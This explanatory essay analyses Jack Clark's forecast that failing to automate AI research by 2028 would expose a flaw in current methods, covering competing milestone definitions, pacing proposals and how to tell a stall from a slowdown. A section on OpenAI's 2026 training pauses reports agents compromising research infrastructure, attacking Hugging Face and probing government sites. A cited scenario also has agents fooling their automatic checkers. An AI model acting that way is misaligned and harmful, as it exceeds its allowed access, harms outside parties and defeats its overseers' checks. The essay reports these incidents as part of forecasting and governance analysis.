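# If AI research is not automated by the predicted date: paradigm flaw, stall or slow progress

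## The forecast that failure by 2028 would reveal a flaw

Automated AI research is AI research and development that AI systems do on their own, up to the point of building their own successors. On 4 May 2026, in his newsletter *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave it about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. He wrote that if it did not arrive, the miss would have "revealed some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and it would take human invention to move things forward.

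Clark defends his 60% estimate over several thousand words but covers what the other 40% would mean in one sentence. Taken literally, that sentence assigns the whole 40% to a flaw in the methods, leaving none for slow progress, a chip shortage or a forecast that was slightly too early. He may have meant it loosely. But people often miss technology forecasts by a year or two without concluding that the technology is flawed, so it matters why this forecast should be different.

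### The methods Clark has in mind

The "current paradigm" is a method for making large neural networks useful. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often billions or trillions of them. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next fragment of text or computer code across an enormous body of both. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct answers more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but does not reliably follow instructions.

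The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model problems, have it make many attempts, and adjust its parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely. In an early version, human raters judged which answers were best. Since 2024, much of the gain has come from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics exercise with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. Models trained this way work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers then run them as agents, which use tools such as a command line and repeatedly act and read the results until they finish the task.

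Each generation of AI models improves on the last through scaling and algorithmic progress. Scaling means using a bigger network, more data and more computing power ("compute") with the same methods. By 2020, researchers had found that performance improves along smooth, predictable curves as these inputs grow. But each equal gain in performance has taken roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, so steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs. Algorithmic progress means better network designs, data selection and training procedures, which achieve the same performance with less compute. Todd (2025), in *The case for AGI by 2030*, put the growth of training compute at more than fourfold a year and the gain from algorithms at about threefold. The two multiply, so a developer's "effective" compute was growing about twelvefold a year.

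Scaling takes money, chips and a lot of engineering. Algorithmic progress takes researchers, and Clark's forecast is about replacing them.

### Why one milestone matters so much to forecasts

A laboratory has to find, hire and pay human researchers, who need sleep, but it can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allow. If those copies build a better AI system, it is also a better researcher, and the next round goes faster. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay that Clark co-wrote, says that the company has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable. The mathematician I. J. Good named the extreme version an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

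An idealised case shows where the word "explosion" comes from. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to develop, and each generation is good enough at research to halve the time the next one takes. New generations then arrive after 1 year, 1.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Nobody expects exactly that, because experiments need chips, which extra researchers do not supply. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (March 2026) reports that experts disagree widely about how much faster AI would improve with automated researchers. But even a modest speed-up would compound, because each generation would shorten the development of the next.

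A forecast about AI in 2032 depends heavily on whether the milestone is reached in 2028. If it is, several years of faster progress follow. If it isn't, progress continues at whatever pace human researchers with AI assistants can keep up, and everything the forecaster expected to follow the milestone is delayed.

### Mostly Lego

Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and concludes that it is mostly like Lego. He says researchers take a system that works, scale up part of it, engineer a fix for whatever breaks and scale it again. Many other experiments repeat earlier ones with different settings, and AI can choose which settings to vary. He thinks ideas that change the economics of the whole field are rare, and that the field advances mainly through persistence. His examples of such ideas are the transformer, the network design behind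 today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network runs on any given input.

If that is right, automating AI research mostly means automating engineering, and Clark could cite a lot of evidence on that.

| Task | Earlier result | Result Clark cited in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve real issues in software projects (SWE-bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9% |
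| Reproduce a research paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Build systems for machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speed up the training code of a small language model (Anthropic's own test) | 2.9 times faster, May 2025 | 52 times faster, April 2026 |
| Longest task an AI completes half the time, in skilled human working time (METR, an evaluation group) | about 30 seconds, 2022 | about 12 hours, 2026 |

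For comparison, a human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the training code in the fourth row four times faster. The last row matters most to his argument, because much of a researcher's day is spent on jobs that take a few hours: cleaning data, launching experiments, reading the output. By 2026 the models could finish such jobs alone.

Clark concedes that every benchmark has its own defects and bases his argument on the pattern across all of them. One weakness of that pattern is that most of the tasks come with an automatic check of success, the condition under which reinforcement learning works best. On a harder test, PostTrainBench, AI agents had to improve small open models by further training, a job close to what laboratories do. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, against 51% for the versions that human researchers had made. Clark concluded that AI could already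 automate vast parts of AI *engineering*, perhaps all of it, and that nobody yet knew how much of AI *research* this covered.

### The part he doubted

Clark put the chance for 2027 at only 30% because he thought that AI research needs some unorthodox insight, and that AI systems had not yet shown it "in a transformative and major way". His evidence in May was thin. A team of mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and judged one of them interesting. Clark also cited Move 37, a startling move that the program AlphaGo played against a human Go champion in 2016. Nothing more impressive had followed in the next ten years, which he considered weak evidence against machine creativity.

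Creativity is therefore the obvious candidate for the "fundamental deficiency", although Clark does not name one. But this reading fits poorly with his statement that even relatively uncreative AI systems could probably push themselves forward, only more slowly than inventive ones. If so, a shortage of insight would delay the milestone without preventing it, and missing it by the end of 2028 might only mean that progress is slow. Concluding that a miss reveals a fundamental flaw requires assuming that scaling and routine improvement would never supply the missing insight. Clark does not argue for this assumption, and his remark about scaling weighs against it, since he expected that models might become creative enough to stand in for human researchers if the trends continued.

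*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a different estimate. It puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, recently doubled from around 15%. At 30%, a miss is the expected outcome and needs little explanation. The researcher Herbie Bradley objected to the Lego picture. In The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he accepts that models will take over junior research work but doubts that they will soon manage higher-level work, such as putting together a long-term research agenda that fills a real gap.

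### Five months later

On 12 October, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 476* that self-improving AI now looked more likely to become possible in 2027, whereas he had previously leaned towards 2028. Both of his reasons concerned creativity. AI systems had produced a series of mathematical results that looked inventive, and a new benchmark suggested that they were acquiring research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

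In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on eight fixed research problems and draw conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent did the implementation. A model that matches the best human expert's result with half the experimental compute has a taste ratio of 2, meaning twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn found that the ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but the final score each model reached showed no such break. This is good evidence about the Lego end of research but weaker evidence about the general-relativity end, because Sherburn gave the models their problems. Choosing which problem to work on is a large part of what Clark, and especially Bradley, had in mind.

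In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, Clark bridged that gap by arguing that breakthroughs at the frontier of science require creativity, that AI systems were now making some of them, and that this ability should be expected to carry over to other fields, including AI research. That may well be right, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and nobody can check a research agenda that way.

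Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI models were improving at an accelerating rate, and Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI takes over AI research. As of December 2026, a failure to automate AI research by the end of 2028 would therefore run against the trend. Clark did not say in October whether he would still interpret such a failure as he did in May.

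### The same inference with later dates

Like Clark, Todd ties two possible outcomes to a date. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the version of his article on the website of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that the world will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work, so the milestone is broader than Clark's. Todd's reasoning also differs. He argues that performance gains need exponential growth in investment and in the research workforce, and that this growth starts to hit bottlenecks around 2030. Progress would then slow even if the methods were sound, because nobody could keep multiplying the money and the chips at the same rate.

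A commenter on the online forum LessWrong wrote that if language models have not scaled to full automation of AI research by 2030 to 2032, it would be much more likely that a new paradigm is needed. By then, further growth in compute would have to wait for new chip factories, and developers would have used up the easily available text for pretraining. This is a more careful version of Clark's inference, because it tests current methods after they have had nearly all the compute and data they will get quickly. At the end of 2028, a defender of those methods could still argue that the next tenfold increase might be enough. However, Todd expects progress to slow around the later date for lack of inputs, so a forecaster would have to work out whether the methods had failed or only lacked inputs.

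### What has to be true

Clark's sentence about a miss packs together three claims, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the next.

1. *There is a clear milestone to miss.* Clark himself describes it in more than one way. In the essay it is an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and also a frontier model that is able to train one. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an interview three days later, it is a system that a person could tell to make a better version of itself and then leave alone. OpenAI has dated goals of its own, with other wordings. By some of these standards the end of 2028 might be a hit and by others a miss.

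2. *A miss would mean that the methods have a flaw.* This needs more than the absence of the milestone. It needs the flaw to be a better explanation than the alternatives, among them a slower supply of chips, a deliberate pause, and a forecast that was simply a year or three too early.

3. *The flaw would hold up progress until people invent something.* Even a real gap in current methods might yield to more scaling, or to a workaround. And AI systems that fall short of full automation might help find the missing idea, in which case "human invention" would be only part of the story.

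Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, granting the ones before it, should give the whole sentence about 51%.

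## What would count as missing the deadline

OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project each word the milestone differently from Clark, but people tend to discuss all these versions as one milestone.

### Six versions of the milestone

Clark opens the May essay with a third wording, "no-human-involved AI R&D". That phrase describes how a laboratory works, whereas "could plausibly build its own successor" describes what a system could do if allowed. The version in which a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) trains its successor is easier to satisfy, because training is a narrower job than research. A model might rerun its developers' recipe with twice the compute, fix whatever broke and produce a better model without having any research ideas. Anyone who thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego would call that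 most of the job, but Bradley would disagree because he doubts that models will soon manage a long-term research agenda.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders would have to guess whether the milestone had been reached. A company could also reach it while people still chose every experiment. The group's Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to what Clark means. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes it as an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research.

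OpenAI's date falls nine months before Clark's. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" working under human supervision by March 2028. This system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than today's agents need, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who considers automating AI research easier than automating it in a way that keeps people in the process.

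Amodei gives the strictest definition. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he describes "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as models building their successors, which then build their own, "without any human intervention and understanding". He wants the law to prevent it.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| No-human-involved AI R&D | Plausibly build its own successor | Nothing |
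| Frontier model trains its successor | Carry out the training by itself | Possibly choose the research ideas |
| Automated Coder | Be worth more to the leading company than all its software engineers | Direct the research |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researchers | Nothing that the AI could not do |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Advance AI research | Supervise |
| Full RSI | Build successors that build successors | Neither intervene nor understand |

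Suppose OpenAI announces a supervised AI researcher in March 2028 that does 90% of the company's research, but by December nobody has let such a system run unsupervised. OpenAI has met its goal and the Automated Coder has almost certainly arrived, but AI research with no human involved has not. Applying Clark's sentence about a "fundamental deficiency" here would mean calling methods flawed when they had just taken over nearly all the work.

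### A goal that OpenAI set and graded

One of OpenAI's dated research goals has already come due. Chief executive Sam Altman announced it in an October 2025 livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he thought it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Neither phrase specifies a task length, a success rate or a limit on human help.

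On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI did not say what success rate would meet the goal, and its definition does not limit how often a person can correct the system. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once.

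Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade", and that nobody outside the company could check the work. It proposed watching whether better models arrive faster than they used to. Outsiders can observe that, but more chips would also speed up releases, whether people or AI did the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI's figures for agent work show how much work the company hands to agents, but not how many researchers those agents could replace.

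OpenAI conceded much of this. It called its measurements preliminary and said that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. I wouldn't expect better from a company's first attempt at such a measurement, but the episode affects how to interpret the March 2028 deadline.

An announcement of success from OpenAI would be weak evidence, because a company that writes its own definition of a goal will usually meet it. For the same reason, an admission of failure would be much stronger evidence.

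### Four hard cases

If an AI trains a small model from start to finish, that should not count as reaching the milestone. Clark expects such a demonstration within a year or two but thinks frontier models may be harder, since they cost far more and take a lot of people working extremely hard. In one of his own examples, a team of AI agents beat an Anthropic-designed baseline on an alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but the result did not carry over to a production model. A small demonstration would still matter to the argument about a flaw in the paradigm. If AI systems could reliably build a model for a million dollars but nobody would trust them with a billion, the obstacle might be the cost of a mistake rather than a flaw.

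In another case, an AI does all the work on a frontier model and people only approve the spending. This fails a literal reading of "no human involved" but meets OpenAI's wording. Whether it should count as automation depends largely on what the approvers contribute. They are only giving permission if the model would turn out just as good when they approved every request unread. But if they reject half the proposed runs, and most of those would have failed, they are supplying research judgment that the AI has not automated.

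A company might also reach the milestone and keep it secret. Clark relied mainly on public information, such as papers and released products, and a judge who did the same at the end of 2028 could wrongly conclude that the deadline had been missed. Companies have a motive to announce success early, but a law restricting self-improving AI would give them a motive to delay the announcement. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help reveal hidden progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them employee-like access, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

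The hardest case is an AI that could do the research but isn't allowed to. Anthropic has adopted a small rule of this kind, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Under a longer ban, an AI might meet the criterion "could plausibly build its successor" without meeting "builds its successor". Clark's inference depends on what the AI could do, because a ban is not evidence about the methods. But ability is much harder to check, since the most convincing proof that an AI can build its successor is for it to build one.

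### The brakes already in use

Research can be delayed while models are still improving, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, by which time its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

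OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Meeting the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that under the new procedures, staff must pause the run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In September OpenAI paused training again after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted as the second pause in three months.

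A two-week pause does not necessarily cost two weeks of progress. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. If Astra-class work had been using *A* processors and everything else *B*, then

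0.172*B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9*A*.

Astra had therefore held about a quarter of the compute in these workloads, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls shifts to other research. This evidence covers one week of one kind of training, and it measures processor use, not research progress. Work on weaker models helps build Astra's successor only to the extent that the lessons carry over.

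### Proposals to go slower on purpose

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing" by August. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht distinguishes pacing from a pause and defines it as choosing how fast development goes, speeding up or slowing down according to how well society can cope. Leicht expects governments to try it fairly soon, but complains that no one knows what it would mean in practice.

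Amodei has given the most detailed answer from inside a leading company. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement, and rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models during its first 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a voluntary first step. Amodei has also announced that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

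How much would these measures move the date? Lifland ran them through the AI Futures Project's model, and the median delays were short:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks |
| One pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |

The first figure is based on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low and stresses the wide uncertainty. The delays are short because research continues during the wait, using the previous model. Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, dismissed the 14-day rule as hopelessly inadequate.

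If these figures are roughly right, the slowdowns that companies have announced could explain missing the date by a few months, but a delay of several years would take much stronger measures. Lifland and colleagues want a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

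It is unclear whether OpenAI's pauses count as an outside brake. The company stopped because its models had misbehaved, and a laboratory that cannot leave a model unattended cannot use it to do research without people. A defender of Clark's inference could argue that this unreliability is the flaw. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. But OpenAI restarted some of the work once it had better security and monitoring, as one would expect if engineering can solve the problem. A pause that ends once engineers fix the problem is a delay, but if pauses grew longer with each generation of models despite better safeguards, that would be evidence against the methods themselves.

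### Forecasting "as fast as is technically feasible"

The AI Futures Project found that its forecasters had been answering different questions. Its supplementary materials implied that their dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. But the group had given this little thought, and some members had assumed that the dates excluded such slowdowns. In 2026 it made every forecast conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is.

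This separates the technical question from the political one, which require different evidence. Benchmarks and computing budgets help predict what the methods can do, but are little help in predicting what Congress will do. A reader can combine the technical forecast with their own estimate of the politics. But if a serious slowdown happens, nobody will observe the world that the forecast describes. Someone could estimate how many months the slowdown delayed progress and adjust the date, as Lifland's calculations do, but the adjustment would come from the same model whose forecast was being tested.

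Clark states no such condition. His 60% therefore seems to allow for whatever happens, including pauses, but his conclusion about a flaw makes sense only if nothing outside the methods got in the way. His figure and one from the AI Futures Project measure different quantities, and their milestones also differ.

### A question fixed in advance

A fair version of the question might read: "By 31 December 2028, will an AI system have produced a model that beats its developer's previous best on a named set of tests, doing everything from choosing the experiments to running the final training, while people only granted or refused money, computing power and security clearance?" This would exclude the small demonstration but allow people to approve spending. It would also exclude OpenAI's supervised researcher if the supervisors were still choosing between ideas.

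Someone outside the company would have to judge whether the deadline was met, with access to the records of who decided what. The verdict would have to come later, perhaps a year after the deadline, so that a secret success had time to become public. If an AI could do the work but was not allowed to, the judge could accept a trial at a fraction of frontier scale that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

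The rule for counting pauses also has to be settled before anyone knows the result. The simplest rule would extend the deadline by a day for every day of a pause, but OpenAI's shift of compute from Astra to other models suggests this is too generous. A better rule would list the events that count, such as a legal ban or a halt to all frontier training, and assign each a delay in advance. Companies would log each pause and its cause when it happened. Otherwise, in January 2029, people will be able to blame every disappointment on a pause or ignore the pauses altogether, depending on whether they believe in the methods.

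## Stall, slowdown and paradigm limit

If a judge ruled in 2030 that nobody had automated AI research by the end of 2028, the ruling would not show how fast AI was improving at the deadline. Clark's claim depends on that speed, because he expected a miss to mean that progress would wait for human invention. People often use "stall", "slowdown" and "limit" interchangeably to describe lost speed.

### Two observations and one cause

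A stall means near-zero gains on a stated measure over a stated period, whatever the cause. A slowdown means gains on that measure continue, but at a clearly lower rate than before. Anyone with the data can check for either without a theory of how AI works.

A paradigm limit is a level of ability that current methods cannot pass because of a flaw, meaning something they lack that more compute, more data and routine improvement would not supply. Nobody can identify such a limit from a chart alone, because a stall or slowdown could also have other causes, such as a shortage of chips.

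"Near zero" and "clearly lower" must be defined with numbers. On an index that has gained 15 points a year, a forecaster might call average growth of less than 2 points a year over two years a stall, and growth of 2 to 8 points a slowdown. Other thresholds would also work if the forecaster sets them beforehand. The length of the period matters because AI improves in jumps, so measuring from one big release to just before the next would show a stall.

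### Four combinations

A flaw in the methods and a stall in the results can occur together or separately.

| | Gains stop | Gains continue |
|---|---|---|
| The methods have a flaw | Models reach a ceiling on almost everything | Models keep improving at checkable tasks but never take over research |
| The methods have no flaw | Investors withdraw, or governments ban large training runs | AI automates research on time, or a few years late |

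The top left is the familiar scenario in which AI progress stalls. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes it in its "Plateau" scenario. Models still make basic reasoning errors, good data runs short, and agents learn to fool their automatic checkers instead of mastering the tasks. The scenario placed this in 2026, but models improved faster that year than before.

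Progress could stall for lack of money even if the paradigm has no flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, puts the compute for one frontier training run at about $500 million and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If sales disappointed, companies might cut that spending sharply. Models would then stop improving even if the next tenfold increase in compute would have worked, and nobody would find out because no company would have paid to try it.

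The bottom right needs no drama. A forecaster who said 2028 might simply have been two years early.

### Rising scores, unautomated research

The top-right case is that AI keeps improving as fast as ever for years while people still do the research. It gets the least attention, and neither Clark's inference nor Todd's allows for it.

Progress toward automating AI research could be slow because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results can be checked. AI systems would keep improving at mathematics and programming but hardly improve at choosing a research agenda. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, describes a similar slow scenario. In it, scaling training data and model size yields less than before. Reasoning models keep producing more impressive benchmark results, but only on neatly separable tasks with right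 and wrong answers. Human researchers hand over the parts of their work that they can separate out, and they work only about twice as fast.

The figure of two follows from Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose half of AI research is checkable. When AI does that half 10 times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. At 100 times it reaches 1.98, and at 1,000 times 1.998. A benchmark made of checkable tasks would record a hundredfold improvement between the first and last of those figures, while the laboratory would hardly notice a difference.

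Some of the essay's details now look wrong. It predicted that pundits would still be announcing "the Year of the Agent" well past 2030, but by early 2026 agents were completing half of the 12-hour jobs that METR gave them. Sherburn's results on research taste also count against the scenario, which assumed that judging experiments would remain unautomated. But the models in those results did not choose their own problems, and whatever part of research AI cannot do still limits the overall speed-up. If that part is a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, which would transform the field but fall short of Clark's milestone.

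*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), describes two futures of this kind. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", systems get better at coding and proving theorems but cannot chain tasks together towards a larger goal. In "Forgetful AI", systems improve at most things, including creativity, but fail at tasks, such as long research projects, that require them to learn something lasting that was not in their training data. The paper classifies the first as stalled progress and the second as continued rapid progress, although in both a flaw prevents AI from automating research.

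### Three worlds behind one headline

Suppose an index of AI ability has gained 15 points a year while the compute in the largest training runs grew 3.5-fold a year, and, for now, that compute alone drives the gains. Since log₁₀ 3.5 ≈ 0.54, each tenfold increase in compute has added 15 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 28 points. If newspapers then reported that progress had collapsed, at least three different situations would fit the report.

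In world A, compute keeps growing 3.5-fold a year but the index gains 1 point a year, so a tenfold increase in compute now adds only about 2 points. Developers spend more than ever on models barely better than the last ones, and companies with very different budgets get nearly equal scores. A paradigm limit is the leading explanation, though a shortage of data, which is not a flaw in the methods, would look similar. If developers have used up the good text, extra compute only reprocesses what the model has already seen.

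In world B, compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. Gains fall in proportion to its logarithm:

15 × log 1.4 / log 3.5 ≈ 4 points a year.

The index on its own shows progress falling by nearly three-quarters. Taking compute into account shows that this is a slowdown in which the methods work as well as they ever did: a tenfold increase in compute still adds 28 points, so a developer who can greatly increase compute still gets a large gain in ability.

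World B would look milder if better algorithms had supplied half of the 15 points and continued at the same rate. The yearly gain would then be 9.5 points, with 7.5 from algorithms and 2 from the other half. But some of the best algorithmic ideas may work only in very large systems, and then the algorithmic half would shrink too. Hobbs and colleagues cite analyses on both sides.

In world C, ability still rises by 15 points a year, but the test behind the index no longer has enough hard questions. Suppose each 15 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5. If today's model gets half the questions right, its successors will score 82%, 95% and 99% over the next three years. The yearly gains are 32, 13 and 4 percentage points, although ability rises by the same amount each time. Every company's models cluster just below 100% on this test, while their scores on a newer, harder test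 rise rapidly.

| After three years | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 43-fold | 2.7-fold | 43-fold |
| Rise in ability | 3 points | 12 points | 45 points |
| Points per tenfold increase in compute | 2 | 28 | 28 |
| What has happened | Stall | Slowdown | Stall on one test |

World C is common. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the best AI systems scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by mathematicians, at its release in 2024 and about 25% a year later. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared even its hardest tier saturated. From then on, a plot of scores on that tier alone would be flat even if AI systems kept improving.

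Worlds A and B are harder to tell apart from outside. If the index is accurate only to within two or three points, one year of data cannot distinguish a gain of 1 from a gain of 4. Three years of data can, but an observer still needs to know how much compute was used, which companies often keep secret.

### A slowdown on one scale, a straight line on another

The three worlds are defined on the assumption that every point on an ability scale represents the same amount of ability. No existing measure is guaranteed to have this property, so whether progress has slowed depends partly on what people plot.

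If the length of task an AI can complete grows from 12 hours to 24, then 36, then 48 in successive years, a chart in hours shows a straight line. A logarithmic chart, which counts doublings, shows a sharp slowdown, because length doubles in the first year and grows by only a third in the last. If length instead doubles every seven months, the logarithmic chart shows a straight line and the chart in hours curves steeply upwards. People could describe either path as "steady" progress. Starting from 12 hours, an AI would take about 82 years to reach 1,000-hour tasks on the first path and less than four years on the second.

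Prediction error, which developers track during pretraining, has the opposite problem, because it makes steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the avoidable error. The error falls from 1.00 to 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, so the improvements shrink from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.13 even though the methods work exactly as predicted. Judged by this measure alone, progress would have seemed to be slowing in any year since scaling began.

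Revenue, by contrast, makes progress look better than it is. If sales rise tenfold for every 15 points on the index, they would still grow by about 85% a year in world B, where progress has slowed by nearly three-quarters. Most investors would call that a boom. Revenue can even rise during a complete stall, as customers find new uses for the same model.

By one measure, OpenAI had stalled when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues note that voters on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences, did not prefer it to the older GPT-4o. But GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, against 42% for GPT-4o, and the length of coding task the models could finish 80% of the time rose from 2 minutes to 26. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted suggested that most users never ask anything hard enough to reveal the difference. Users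 had also complained that GPT-5's tone was cold, which has nothing to do with ability.

Automating research requires completing long tasks and solving unfamiliar problems, so task length deserves more weight than users' votes in answering Clark's question. None of these scales is the single correct one, however.

### When processors stopped getting faster

Sometimes a physical limit causes a real stall, and the technology carries on anyway. For three decades, the clock speed of computer processors (how many steps a chip takes each second) climbed from under a million to several billion. As transistors shrank, engineers could lower the voltage, which kept faster chips from overheating. This stopped working around 2004, because very small transistors leak current if the voltage drops too far. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion steps per second that year, and the company cancelled a 4 billion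 version.

Transistor counts kept growing, from 125 million in the Pentium 4 to 16 billion in Apple's M1 chip of 2020, 128 times as many. The M1 ran at about 3.2 billion steps per second. Engineers used the extra transistors to do many things at once, first by putting several processor cores on a chip and then with graphics chips that have thousands. The drawback for programmers was that a program written as one long sequence of steps no longer got faster by itself every year. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time, and the AI boom of the following decades ran on such chips.

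Hobbs and colleagues use Moore's law, the steady doubling in the computing power of chips, as their historical parallel for continued progress. If they had picked clock speed, the same industry in the same years would have served equally well as a parallel for a stall. Someone who forecast in 2003 that clock speeds were near a limit would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to infer that computing was near a limit too.

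### How much of the paradigm is in question

"The current paradigm" can refer to any of several nested categories. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design also used for images and sound. Transformers belong to deep learning, the family of many-layered neural networks that learn from data. Deep learning is in turn part of the broader category of neural networks, which includes designs that almost nobody uses at scale.

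Clark most plausibly means the leading companies' whole approach, from pretraining to agents. If the flaw lay in text prediction or in the transformer, the same companies could look for a replacement with the same chips and staff. If it lay in deep learning as a whole, most of what their researchers know would be of little use. The blogger Scott Alexander draws these layers as a tree, and the time a repair would take depends largely on how far up the tree the flaw is.

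By one account, a paradigm has already ended. Hobbs and colleagues call training models to reason "a notable departure from the previous paradigm" of predicting the next word. A sceptic who said in 2023 that next-word prediction alone would soon disappoint could claim to have been partly right, since developers turned to a new idea in 2024. The change took human invention, but no stall followed because the new idea arrived before the old approach ran out. Whether this counts for or against Clark's inference depends on which layer he meant.

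### "Stalls" and "slows" in official scenarios

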